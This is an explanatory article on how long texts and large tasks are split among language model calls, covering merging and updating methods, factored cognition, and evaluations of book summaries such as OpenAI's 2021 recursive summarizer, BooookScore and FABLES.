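# Splitting long documents and whole-text tasks among language model calls

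## Cutting up a long task and the question it raises

A language model works in calls. Each call takes in some text and produces some text, and the model carries nothing over to the next call unless someone puts it into that call's input. The context window is the amount of text that fits into one call, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since 2021, researchers and companies have handled texts longer than the window, and tasks too large for one call, by cutting the input into chunks, working on each chunk in a separate call and combining the results. People now use this method to summarize books, answer questions about long reports, run research projects with teams of agents and write large programs. This raises the question of whether some part of the system has to represent the whole task and, if so, what information it has to hold.

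### Why systems cut up long inputs

The most obvious reason to split a long text was that it didn't fit in the model's context window. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI summarized novels with GPT-3 models that could take 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Two years later, in *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window on books that averaged 190,000 tokens. Leading models now take up to a million tokens, as Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Context Length*, so a single novel fits easily, but a large codebase or a company's archive often still doesn't.

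*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons to split a text: the limited context window and the computation that long inputs require. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length. If a text is cut into three equal chunks, each chunk needs about a ninth of the comparisons, so all three together need about a third. The real saving is smaller because other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, and the calls that combine the results need computation too. The three calls can also run at the same time.

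Splitting a book also makes its summary easier to check. Someone who has not read a novel cannot tell whether a summary of it is good, and reading it takes many hours, as Wu and colleagues point out in OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). But anyone can judge a summary of ten pages after reading those pages, and a summary of summaries after reading those summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting human demonstrations or judgments for whole books, without the intermediate summaries, would cost over fifty times as much per item. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of the paper, a commenter describes the project as mainly "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight" and treats the short window as a separate issue. Longer windows do not make checking easier, because a person still has to read the book or find a way around reading it.

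### Four arrangements, tried on one novel

Suppose a mystery novel of 300,000 tokens is cut into three chunks of 100,000. In the first chunk, guests gather at a country house and, in one of many small events, the housekeeper stops the hall clock because its chimes keep her employer awake. In the second, a maid finds the employer dead, and his nephew tells the police that he was in bed at the time of the death, listening to the hall clock strike eleven. In the third, a detective accuses the nephew and says only that the clock gave him away.

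Hierarchical merging uses three calls to summarize the three chunks and a fourth to merge the summaries. The calls that read original text are leaf tasks; a call that reads only the results of earlier calls is a composition task. For a longer book, more levels of calls merge the summaries until one is left. In this novel, the first call loses the stopped clock. Nobody has died yet, so even a good summary would leave out such a small detail in a busy house. The merging call then receives an accusation based on a clock, without the information needed to explain it. Wu and colleagues saw that calls on later passages may lack context, so they added to each call's input as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. These summaries identify the nephew for the third call, but they can't restore a detail that the first summary left out.

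Incremental updating goes through the chunks in order and revises one running summary. Each call after the first receives the summary so far and the text of the next chunk. When the summary exceeds its length limit, another call compresses it. Chang and colleagues compared this method with hierarchical merging because they suspected that summarizing late chapters without the early ones would produce incoherent summaries, especially for books that jump between times or narrators. Incremental updating is slower because each call has to wait for the previous one. The running summary must also still include the clock when a call reaches the alibi. Both methods remain in use; *BookAsSumQA* (2025) adopts them from Chang and colleagues and gives 2,048 tokens as an example chunk size.

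In map-reduce, every chunk gets the same question, such as "How do we know who killed him?", and a final call combines the partial answers. Knowing the question helps a call decide what to keep, but the first chunk doesn't contain the murder, so the call that reads it may well answer that it found nothing relevant. The name can be confusing because LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building on language models, uses "map-reduce" for hierarchical merging and "refine" for incremental updating, as Chang and colleagues note. The distinction matters because a general summary and an answer to a set question will lose different details.

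An agent is a model that takes several steps on its own, usually with tools such as search. In an orchestrator-worker system, a lead agent plans the work, gives subtasks to worker agents with separate contexts, and combines their results. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning*, an Anthropic paper, describes a similar method called "factored decomposition", in which a model writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context, and then works from the answers. A lead agent can also assign more work after it receives results. When the worker on the third chunk reports the detective's remark, the lead can send another worker back through the earlier chunks to look for clocks, but it will do so only if it recognizes that the remark needs explaining.

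### Holistic tasks

How much this matters depends on the task. If the question is when the nephew's train arrived, a single sentence contains the answer, so one call finds it and the others return nothing. Yang (2024), in *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?*, calls this retrieval and contrasts it with holistic understanding, where much or all of the text is relevant and its order often matters. Yang was discussing methods that split the computation inside a model, and judged them harmless for retrieval but doubtful for holistic understanding. The same reasoning applies to separate calls.

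Yang's formal version helps to show why. Let λ be the length of the shortest continuous stretch of text that is enough to answer a question, and k the number of such stretches in the text. In the simplest version, a reader who sees one part of the text can answer only if that part contains one of the k stretches in full. A model that sees only a chunk shorter than λ therefore cannot answer the question, however good the model is. For the question about the train, λ is the length of one sentence. To recognize that the nephew's alibi is false, a reader needs the whole stretch from the housekeeper in the first chunk to the police interview in the second.

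A task can need the whole text and still be easy to split, however. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) use the Wikipedia article on New York City as their example in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* A question about the city's population needs one snippet. Counting the article's syllables needs every word, but it is easy to divide because each chunk can be counted separately and the counts added. Working out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy needs two separate passages. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world needs much of the article, and the relevant material is mixed with irrelevant material.

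Tasks that are hard to split are holistic in a stricter sense, meaning that the answer depends on relations among many parts of the text rather than on a few passages. One example is checking whether the detective's solution fits everything the guests said and did that evening. Another is deciding what belongs in a good summary, because the importance of an early scene depends on how the book ends.

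Goldman and colleagues describe such differences by scope, which is how much information a task needs, and dispersion, which is how hard that information is to find. They left both without a formula. Qin and colleagues supply formulas. If L is the length of the text in tokens, S the number of tokens of evidence, and H the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, then

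Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is thus the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. They add reasoning depth, the number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose the passage where the clock stops starts at token 20,000, the alibi passage ends at token 150,000, and together they take up 100 tokens. Scope is then about 0.03 percent and dispersion about 0.43. Depth is two, because the lookups can run in parallel but the comparison needs their results.

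By these measures the alibi is a modest problem, and it is not holistic because it involves only two passages. A summary tree can still fail on it, because nothing marks the stopped clock as evidence until one has read the alibi. The positions of the passages do not capture this obscurity, which Goldman and colleagues count as part of dispersion. Once the system has cut up the text, one call reads about the clock and a different call reads the alibi. A holistic task involves many such difficulties.

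### Where the question comes from

The argument over whether somebody has to see the whole task is older than the book summaries. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sought a way to train AI systems on tasks too large for a person to perform or even judge, such as designing a transit system. In their method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current AI system, and uses their answers to decide on an overall answer. For the transit system, some copies might estimate costs while others work out which passengers it would serve badly, and the person would weigh the results. The AI system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved system. The method relies on the assumption that a person with several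 copies can do better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that a person asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document may be able to split the question without looking at the entire document, and keep splitting until each piece depends only on isolated facts. They offered this as a hope and left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work.

Ought, a research organization, pursued the broader idea under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* proposes to solve difficult problems with small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture". In its thought experiment, someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question and a hundred fast copies of themselves to help, each also with fifteen minutes. If every copy has a hundred copies of its own, there are ten thousand helpers two levels down. The idea was attractive partly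 because of the oversight it allowed. In what Ought calls a process-based system, people can follow how the task breaks down and supervise the steps of reasoning directly, instead of judging only the final result. Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, took their approach to books directly from this work.

In the original proposal, Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically. They argued that the tree of subquestions only produces training data, so the trained system can still solve the task another way, including holistically. That argument hardly applies to current systems that split up a book or a program, because they run the tree every time.

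The essay *Intuition*, part of a series on factored cognition, argues that one step can never be split up, because a single person still has to use the subanswers to solve the problem in their head. The essay quotes the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah on the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who is said to have seen at once that an answer must be a continued fraction and then asked himself which one. Other mathematicians have since proved most of Ramanujan's results in the ordinary way, which weakens the example as an objection to checkable steps. The objection is stronger when the task is to find the result in the first place. The essay holds that such insights usually come from talent and long experience with similar problems, and helpers who work for a few minutes each cannot build up that experience.

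Other critics viewed the tree as an organization and argued that if no member understands what the whole is doing, the whole may not act sensibly even when every member does. Defenders pointed to companies, which manage things that no employee could do alone. Both sides agreed that people can divide some problems, but they disagreed over whether a hard problem contains even one part that someone has to understand as a whole. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to describe formally what is lost by splitting them.

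### What could represent the whole

In a system of language model calls, "seeing the whole" could refer to at least four different things. Any of them can serve as an integrating component, meaning whatever in the system represents the whole task.

A full-text reader has all the original text in its context at once. When it reads the novel, the clock and the alibi are both in the same call, and no earlier call has omitted either. The simplest case is single-pass reading, where one call gets the entire text and does the entire job. A full-text reader can also be part of a larger system, where it might check a summary that other calls wrote.

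A compressed overview is a summary of the whole text that a call works from, such as the running summary in incremental updating. It is short enough to include in every call's input. Its contents depend on what earlier calls treated as important, and the clock is an example of how that goes wrong.

A coordinator holds the goal and the plan but little or none of the content. Examples are the person in iterated amplification and a lead agent that tracks which worker is searching which chapter without having the chapters in its own context.

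An external record is stored outside every model's context. It can be the full novel in a program variable that calls can search, a timeline of the evening that each worker adds to, or the code repository for a team of agents writing software. The stored novel keeps every word, including those about the stopped clock, but some call still has to identify the clock as something to search for.

Evidence in favor of one of these does not by itself favor the others. If a full-text reader explains the clock and a summary tree fails, the original text was more useful than a compressed overview for that question, but a coordinator that sent a worker back to look for clocks might have done equally well without any single call reading the whole book. If workers do better with a lead agent than without one, that is a reason to have something hold the plan, but it doesn't show whether anything has to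 hold the content. A shared timeline might help only because it keeps names and hours exact, which a longer summary could also have done. Actual systems also mix these components. A lead agent that works from its workers' reports combines a coordinator with a compressed overview, and if the workers save their notes to files, the system has an external record as well. If such a system outperforms a single call, the improvement could come from any of the three, or from the extra computing that a team of agents uses.

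## OpenAI's recursive book summaries, 2021

Wu and colleagues built about the simplest system of this kind. It has no coordinator, and once a call has summarized a passage, no later call can go back to it. The last call comes closest to seeing the whole book, but it receives only a few summaries, usually about three, that together cover the novel. The quality of the final summary therefore depends on what those summaries have kept.

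### Building the tree

A program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. It cuts at chapter ends and blank lines where possible, regardless of the story. A GPT-3 model that Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the same model summarizes the result, and so on up the tree. Wu and colleagues number the levels by height, with the leaf tasks at height 0. An average book had about 200 leaf tasks and 20 at height 1. The call counts in the last two rows below follow from the limit of eight summaries per call.

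| Height | What each call reads | Longest summary | Calls per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 3 | the summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

Each call generally has to shorten its text by a factor of 5 to 10, and this determines how many levels a book needs. If the book has N words, the final summary has M words, and every level divides the length by c, then the number of levels is

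n = log(N / M) / log c

For a book of 100,000 words and a summary of 200, N / M is 500. If c is 10, n is 2.7 and the book needs three levels; if c is 5, n is 3.9 and it needs four. The trees in the experiment typically had four levels, heights 0 to 3. Doubling the length of a book adds less than half a level, so the method can summarize books of any length.

*Romeo and Juliet* is short enough to be summarized in three levels. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts from OpenAI's online demonstration. The play has 25,433 words, the 72 leaf summaries have 5,809, the seven summaries at the next level have 692, and the final summary has 116. The text shrinks by factors of 4.4, 8.4 and 6.0 at the three levels, so the final summary has one word for every 219 in the play.

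The window of 2,048 tokens limits how many earlier summaries a call can receive as context. A leaf task needs 600 tokens for its passage and 128 for its answer, which leaves about 1,320, enough for ten full-length earlier summaries or twenty of half that length. A call in the middle of a novel thus receives an outline of the preceding 5 to 10 percent of the book and nothing from before that. Calls higher up have even less room. Twelve full-length leaf summaries take up 1,536 tokens and the answer takes 192, which leaves only 320, too few for two full-length earlier summaries from height 1. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the preceding text itself, but this worked worse because the window was too short for the model to benefit.

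### Training one call at a time

The training followed a recipe that OpenAI had already used to summarize short online posts, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. First, hired labelers write summaries, and the model learns to imitate them. Then the labelers compare pairs of the model's summaries, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the summarizer so that its summaries score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained by imitation.

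Comparisons were a good use of the labelers' time. At the leaf level, reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, writing a summary took four, and choosing between two summaries took one and a half. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time across them. In a test with a smaller model, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than training on 20,000 written summaries.

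The labelers judged each summary on coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels also on abstraction, which meant describing larger developments and themes instead of listing events. They checked each summary only against the text that the call had received, which for a composition task consists of other summaries. If a leaf summary contains a mistake, a composition call that repeats the mistake therefore counts as accurate, and one that corrects it may count as inaccurate.

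The rewards were just as local, because Wu and colleagues treated every task as a separate episode, and a reward at one point in the tree had no effect on any other. In the country-house mystery, for example, the call that left out the stopped clock would not get a lower reward if the final summary could not explain the detective's solution. The omission may even have raised that call's reward, because the instructions told labelers to penalize unnecessary small details, and the clock would have counted as one.

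Wu and colleagues first trained the model on the leaf tasks at the start of each book. They then added the first composition task, which covers the opening 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and called this group the "first subtree". They trained on tasks from the full tree only later, because a composition task is useful for training only if its input summaries are reasonably good. Each new version of the model also writes different summaries from the version that produced its training inputs, so its inputs at the higher levels differ from those it was trained on. This difference grows toward the top of the tree and the end of the book. More training on leaf tasks generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, which suggests that much of the trouble with composition came from flaws in the leaf summaries.

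### What readers of the books thought

For the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, which took over 12 hours on average, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time when ranking the models' summaries.

Books from 2020 were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, which mattered because a good summary of a famous book may come mostly from the model's memory of its training data rather than from the tree of summaries. When Wu and colleagues gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* with many names replaced, it still called the villain Voldemort. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, GPT-3 beat the best published results on every measure but one without seeing any summary.

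On the new books, over 5 percent of the summaries by the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. OpenAI described a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary, but the model's average was well below the labelers'. The six nonfiction books among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the models' summaries, which Wu and colleagues call weak evidence that the models did better on nonfiction. One possible explanation is that chapters of a history or memoir make sense separately more often than chapters of a novel do. GPT-3 may also have learned more about the nonfiction subjects in training.

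The evaluation used three summaries of each book from each model, which Wu and colleagues varied by changing where the program cut the text. This alone produced significant variation, although which scenes end up in the same passage is arbitrary and should not affect what a summary of the book contains.

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries from any of the separate tasks in the tree. The comparison is a little uneven, because labelers rated the separate tasks against short inputs and the final summaries against a book they had read. Even so, the model earned good ratings at every level of the tree without producing a good summary of the book.

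Training on the whole tree did not help either. Models trained only on the first subtree did about as well on complete books as models trained at every level, even though they had practiced merging only on roughly the first 5 percent of a book. Merging two chapters may take the same skill as merging two halves of a book, or the training at higher levels may have been too poor to teach anything more. The last full-tree model was worse than the one before it, which favors the second explanation. Wu and colleagues reported most of their results with the earlier model.

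OpenAI also used NarrativeQA to test how much information the summaries held. A separate question-answering model received either the final summary or the summaries one level below it, which the final call reads. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, the model scored 21.03 with the lower-level summaries and 18.47 with the final one. An earlier system that looked up passages in the original text scored 32.0 with about a hundredth of the parameters. OpenAI amended its announcement after learning of earlier work with better results.

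In a smaller trial, Wu and colleagues ran the tree again for 100 of the questions, this time putting the question into every call with the instruction to answer it or else summarize whatever was relevant. By their own grading, the final texts clearly answered 29 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries, though the tree was the same and the passages were just as short. For these questions, then, much of the loss had come from calls that left out relevant details because their prompts didn't include the question. The method takes a lot of compute because every new question requires another pass through the book. It also doesn't carry over to summarizing, since what matters in a novel often becomes clear only at the end.

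### Where the story got lost

The model's summaries often read like a list of events. This fault appears mostly in the composition tasks, where the model combines several earlier summaries and could explain how their events relate. *The Vanishing Half*, for example, is about light-skinned Black twins, one of whom hides her origins and marries a white man. One model summary, with an overall score of 4, mentions her eight years of marriage, her lies to her husband about her family, and her niece's romance and laboratory work, but omits the fact that connects these events, which is that she is passing as white. Another summary, of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, omits his presidency.

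Other errors start in the leaf tasks. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The rest of the chapter makes this clear, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A slightly longer passage would be enough to correct this kind of mistake. The labelers' most frequent and serious complaint was a similar problem, that the model confused characters and attributed one person's actions or relationships to another. Wu and colleagues suspect that joining separate summaries made this worse, since it can easily become unclear whom a pronoun or first name refers to.

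In the novel *In an Instant*, the narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Mo survives and investigates. In the model's summary, the crash kills Mo, yet two paragraphs later she attends a wedding and notices her mother standing alone. Some calls probably received passages written in the first person and gave the narrator the wrong name. Each statement sounds reasonable alone, and the contradiction shows only when the two are read together. The final call either had both statements in its input or produced one of them itself, so in this case it had enough text to detect the contradiction. It either failed to do so or had no way to determine which version was right.

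Wu and colleagues also mention mysteries, where a call can drop a clue, like the stopped clock, before anything shows that it matters. One of the better summaries, of the thriller *Big Summer*, shows how this can happen even when the model gets the solution right. It begins with the heroine accepting a job as the face of a fashion label and ends with her suspecting Leela Thakoon of murder, but it leaves out that Leela owns the label, which is in the first sentence of the human summary. The owner's name is a minor fact in the opening chapters, and by the time it matters, the calls are processing other passages. The labelers still gave the summary 5 overall and 5.5 for coherence. A missing connection doesn't make a summary harder to read, so a reader who doesn't know the book is unlikely to notice it.

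Themes that no single passage states are the hardest to capture. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The clock's omission can be traced to the call that dropped it. With such a theme, every leaf summary may be as good as a summary of its passage can be, but the theme will still be missing from the final summary because a composition call cannot detect a pattern in details it never receives. This is a holistic task in the strict sense, and a longer passage helps only to the extent that it contains more of the pattern.

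### How errors build up

Wu and colleagues say that errors at lower levels compound with each composition task. For illustration, suppose each call has a 0.9 probability of keeping a necessary detail, independently of other calls and details. A detail then survives all four levels with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If a conclusion depends on two details from distant parts of the book that first appear together in the final call, each must survive three earlier calls, so both arrive with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. For a theme that depends on ten such details, the probability that all of them arrive is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04.

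Real calls are not independent in this way. A wedding or a death will probably survive every level, while a minor detail such as a stopped clock will probably disappear at the first. For minor details, 0.9 is generous, since each call has to remove 80 to 90 percent of the words. Later calls cannot recover a detail once it is lost. *ConCise* (2026) derives this for a running summary from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a text cannot add information about its source.

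The effect of merging on invented or mistaken facts is less predictable. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify them. But *RAPTOR* (2024), which uses a tree of summaries to look up information, reports that false statements in its summaries were generally minor and did not spread to higher levels. One such statement made two characters sisters without any basis in the text.

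Errors can disappear or survive in later summaries, because compression removes only the unimportant ones, along with other minor details. The supposed sisters would vanish in the next summary. But in the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in OpenAI's demonstration, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, whereas in the play he buys it for himself. He tells the poison to come with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which sounds like a murder plan to anyone who has only that passage. A planned murder is important, so it would make sense to keep it in every later summary. The false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* could survive for the same reason.

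Summaries with high ratings can still contain such errors. The model's summary of *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, received 6 for accuracy. It says that Edward gets a letter from Mark, who has left him $7.3 million. According to the labeler's summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane, and his brother gave Edward the money.

This also limits what people can check using the tree. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* presents the book summarizer as an example of a model helping people evaluate its work. The tree does help with isolated facts, because a person can trace a sentence in the final summary back to the original passage. Tracing the marriage proposal this way would reveal the error to anyone who read a little beyond the passage. But tracing can't uncover omissions, such as the missing fact about the fashion label in the summary of *Big Summer*,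 because no sentence in the summary leads to them.

### Decomposition or training

Wu and colleagues attribute some of these failures to splitting the task and others to how they trained the model. Splitting assumes that the parts can be completed independently, and they doubt that this is true of books. Their examples are the late-revealed clue, the misunderstood request for a hand and the theme scattered across chapters. They attribute the list-like style to training because more reinforcement learning on the final task could in theory correct it, although training at the higher levels went badly in practice.

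Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Summaries get worse toward the top of the tree, and labelers agreed less about which output was better when they found the input summaries less coherent, so the training signal was weakest where the model had most to learn. They did little tuning of the largest model because of the cost. They also drew only about a third of the training tasks from the leaf level, although leaf tasks make up most of the work in a real book, and their best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels in exchange for doing better at the higher ones. They had no good hypothesis for why the last full-tree model was worse at every level, and could not rule out a bug or chance.

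The two kinds of failure are harder to separate than this suggests. Better training could have helped with the misunderstood request, even though that error looks like a consequence of splitting. The labelers' instructions allowed a summary to mark uncertainty with a note such as "[maybe]", so a better-trained leaf call could have left the meaning open, and a call given summaries of the rest of the chapter could have settled it. Training might also have helped with the clock, though that case is harder. If the final summary's score had affected training on the leaf tasks, the model might have learned to spend a few words on odd household details in a country-house mystery, but with 128 tokens per passage it could not have kept many. It is difficult to see how any amount of training would help with the scattered theme, because each call is supposed to leave out whatever is minor in its own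 passage.

The list-like style comes partly from training and partly from the final call's input. More training could teach that call to write about character and theme, but it would still be working from three summaries in which earlier calls had mostly recorded events. A model trained to produce themes from such material might start to invent them.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred a version in which the labeler and the model aimed to summarize the corresponding part of the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and returning to the original text when these were confusing or contradictory. A composition call could then have corrected a bad leaf summary, and a labeler could have rewarded it for doing so. The researchers decided against this version because the models' context windows were too short and because it would have complicated their software and the labelers'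 task. Ou and Lapata later tested a related idea with newer models that follow written instructions without special training. When they added source passages to the summaries at each merge, the share of correct statements in the summary of one novel rose from 59 to 73 percent.

A second remedy would be to let the model decide how to split the task. Wu and colleagues described a general procedure, which they did not use for books, in which a model requests one subtask at a time, so that each request can depend on earlier answers. They expected this to solve some of the problems with fixed cuts, but perhaps not the problem of scattered themes, since a call can request a subtask about a theme only if its input already contains some sign of that theme.

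The experiment does not show how much splitting the books hurt the summaries, because Wu and colleagues did not test a model that reads the whole book. GPT-3's context window was far too short, and they thought that training such a model directly would probably have been infeasible. Only the labelers read the full books. Their summaries were much better than the model's, but they also understood fiction far better than GPT-3. Separating the effects of these two advantages requires a model that can read a novel both whole and in pieces, and such models arrived only a few years later.

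## Counting the errors in merged summaries, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 could summarize a passage or merge several summaries from written instructions alone. OpenAI's method now needed only a few prompts and a program to run them, instead of a specially trained summarizer. Researchers still had to evaluate the summaries, and paying people to read whole novels was as expensive as ever. Chang and colleagues therefore began by asking whether the summaries made sense, which a person can judge without reading the book.

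### Two recipes

Both methods cut a book of length L into L / C chunks, rounded up, where the chunk size C is smaller than the model's context window W. Each chunk ends at a sentence boundary. For hierarchical merging, Chang and colleagues wrote one prompt for summarizing a chunk, one for merging summaries, and one for merging summaries using earlier merged summaries as context. They set a maximum summary length G for each level of the tree and kept each prompt and its input under W − G tokens to leave room for the summary.

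Incremental updating also takes three prompts: one for the first chunk, one for updating the running summary and one for compressing it. The update is the difficult step because, in one call, the model has to select what to add from the new chunk and what to drop from the summary, and rearrange the rest if necessary. It also has to repeat this 92 times for an average book in the collection, which has 190,000 tokens, or 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens.

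### What readers marked as confusing

Chang and colleagues bought 100 books from the previous year and checked that no summaries of them were online. GPT-4 summarized each book in chunks of 4,096 tokens, once by merging and once by updating. Four experienced proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books, but not the books themselves. They marked whatever confused them and wrote down the question it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones, which Chang and colleagues sorted into eight types.

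| Error type | What confuses the reader | Merging, errors per 100 sentences | Updating, errors per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | a person, object or place appears without explanation | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | an event lacks key details | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission | a reason or motive is missing | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| Discontinuity | the story jumps in time or perspective | 1.56 | 2.23 |
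| Duplication | the same information appears twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Salience | a detail contributes nothing to the plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Inconsistency | two statements contradict each other | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Language | the grammar or wording is faulty | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Merging did better on every type of error except inconsistency, where the two methods were about equal. In one inconsistent summary, a man marries his brother to a woman who appears elsewhere as their mother. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the updated summaries were evidently longer, at roughly 38 sentences to 28. Updating produced 2.4 times as many errors as merging, but only 1.7 times as many per sentence, with totals of 21.9 and 12.7 errors per 100 sentences.

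Omissions account for more than half the errors with either method. An omission here means that the summary mentions something but leaves out what a reader needs to understand it. One summary describes a mission to find a character called Caeli but never says what happened to her. Such omissions could result from splitting the book, because one call reads about the mission and another about its outcome. But updating produced more of them than merging, even though the updating calls had a summary of the earlier story. Chang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the instructions for updating are complicated.

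### The score and what raised it

This study took 100 hours and cost $3,000, so Chang and colleagues automated the marking. For a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ, GPT-4 receives the whole summary, one sentence at a time, and a prompt E that defines the eight errors and gives examples. It either names an error or answers "No confusion". The score is the share of sentences with no error:

BooookScore(S) = (1/n) × Σ 1[LLM(E, S, sᵢ) = "No confusion"]

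The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The proofreaders agreed with 79.7 percent of the errors that other people had marked and 78.2 percent of those that GPT-4 had marked. Nobody measured how many errors the people or GPT-4 had missed. The GPT-4 summaries made by merging scored 89.4 based on people's marks and 90.8 based on GPT-4's, while those made by updating scored 82.1 and 82.4.

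Chang and colleagues then compared models, mostly with smaller chunks:

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | failed to follow the instructions |

The two rows for Claude 2 show how much repeated rewriting lowered the score. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, an average book splits into only three, so the model updates its summary twice. The score for updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9 with the larger chunks, while the score for merging hardly changed.

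When the four proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred merging overall in 54 percent of cases and updating in 44 percent. They preferred merging for structure, by 59 percent to 35, and for logical consistency, by 53 to 38, but preferred updating for level of detail, by 83 to 11. The overall margin was small because some proofreaders accepted a less coherent summary in exchange for more detail. Their preferences did not correlate with BooookScore.

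### How a summary can score well and lose the story

Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 had the books, so BooookScore can't detect an omission that leaves no sign in the summary. If the summary of the country-house mystery ends by saying that the detective accuses the nephew because the clock gave him away, a reader will ask how, and the sentence counts as a causal omission. If it ends by saying that the detective exposes the nephew as the murderer, nobody is confused. The second version scores higher, although it contains less of the solution.

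This kind of cutting generally raises the score. A 40-sentence summary with errors in 6 sentences scores 85 percent. Deleting those 6 raises the score to 100 percent, provided the other 34 still make sense.

Claude 2's improvement may be partly of this kind. With the larger chunks, its updated summaries shrank from an average of 657 tokens to 494. Chang and colleagues also examined summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. With large chunks, Claude 2 left out the entire story of the first generation and concentrated on the end of the book. The summaries also contained factual errors. Claude 2 gave a character named Hari the wrong mother, which nobody could detect from the summary. GPT-4 described his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another, so an attentive reader could see that something was wrong.

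### Checking the summaries against the books

Checking whether a summary is faithful to a book requires someone who knows the book. To keep costs down, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people for *FABLES* who had already read recent fiction for pleasure. Together they covered 26 books from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarized each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim and quoted evidence from the book. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

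All five models used hierarchical merging, but with very different chunk sizes:

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
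| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

The books average 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus would have read most of them in one piece, with nothing to merge. Its summaries were by far the most faithful, but chunk size is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4 Turbo read chunks almost fifty times as long as GPT-4's, yet its claims were no more faithful, and readers complained of omissions in more of its summaries. Chronology is the only area where both models with large chunks did better than all three with small ones. That makes sense, since a call that reads a long stretch of the book has the order of events in its input.

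Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 claims that readers had clearly shown to be unfaithful. Most concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. Direct evidence was enough to refute 36.8 percent of the claims, but 50.2 percent required indirect reasoning because the book did not contradict them outright. For example, one summary said that a character stirred up tensions with a palace server. The reader objected that the scene only showed someone being protective, and that nothing in the book implied tension.

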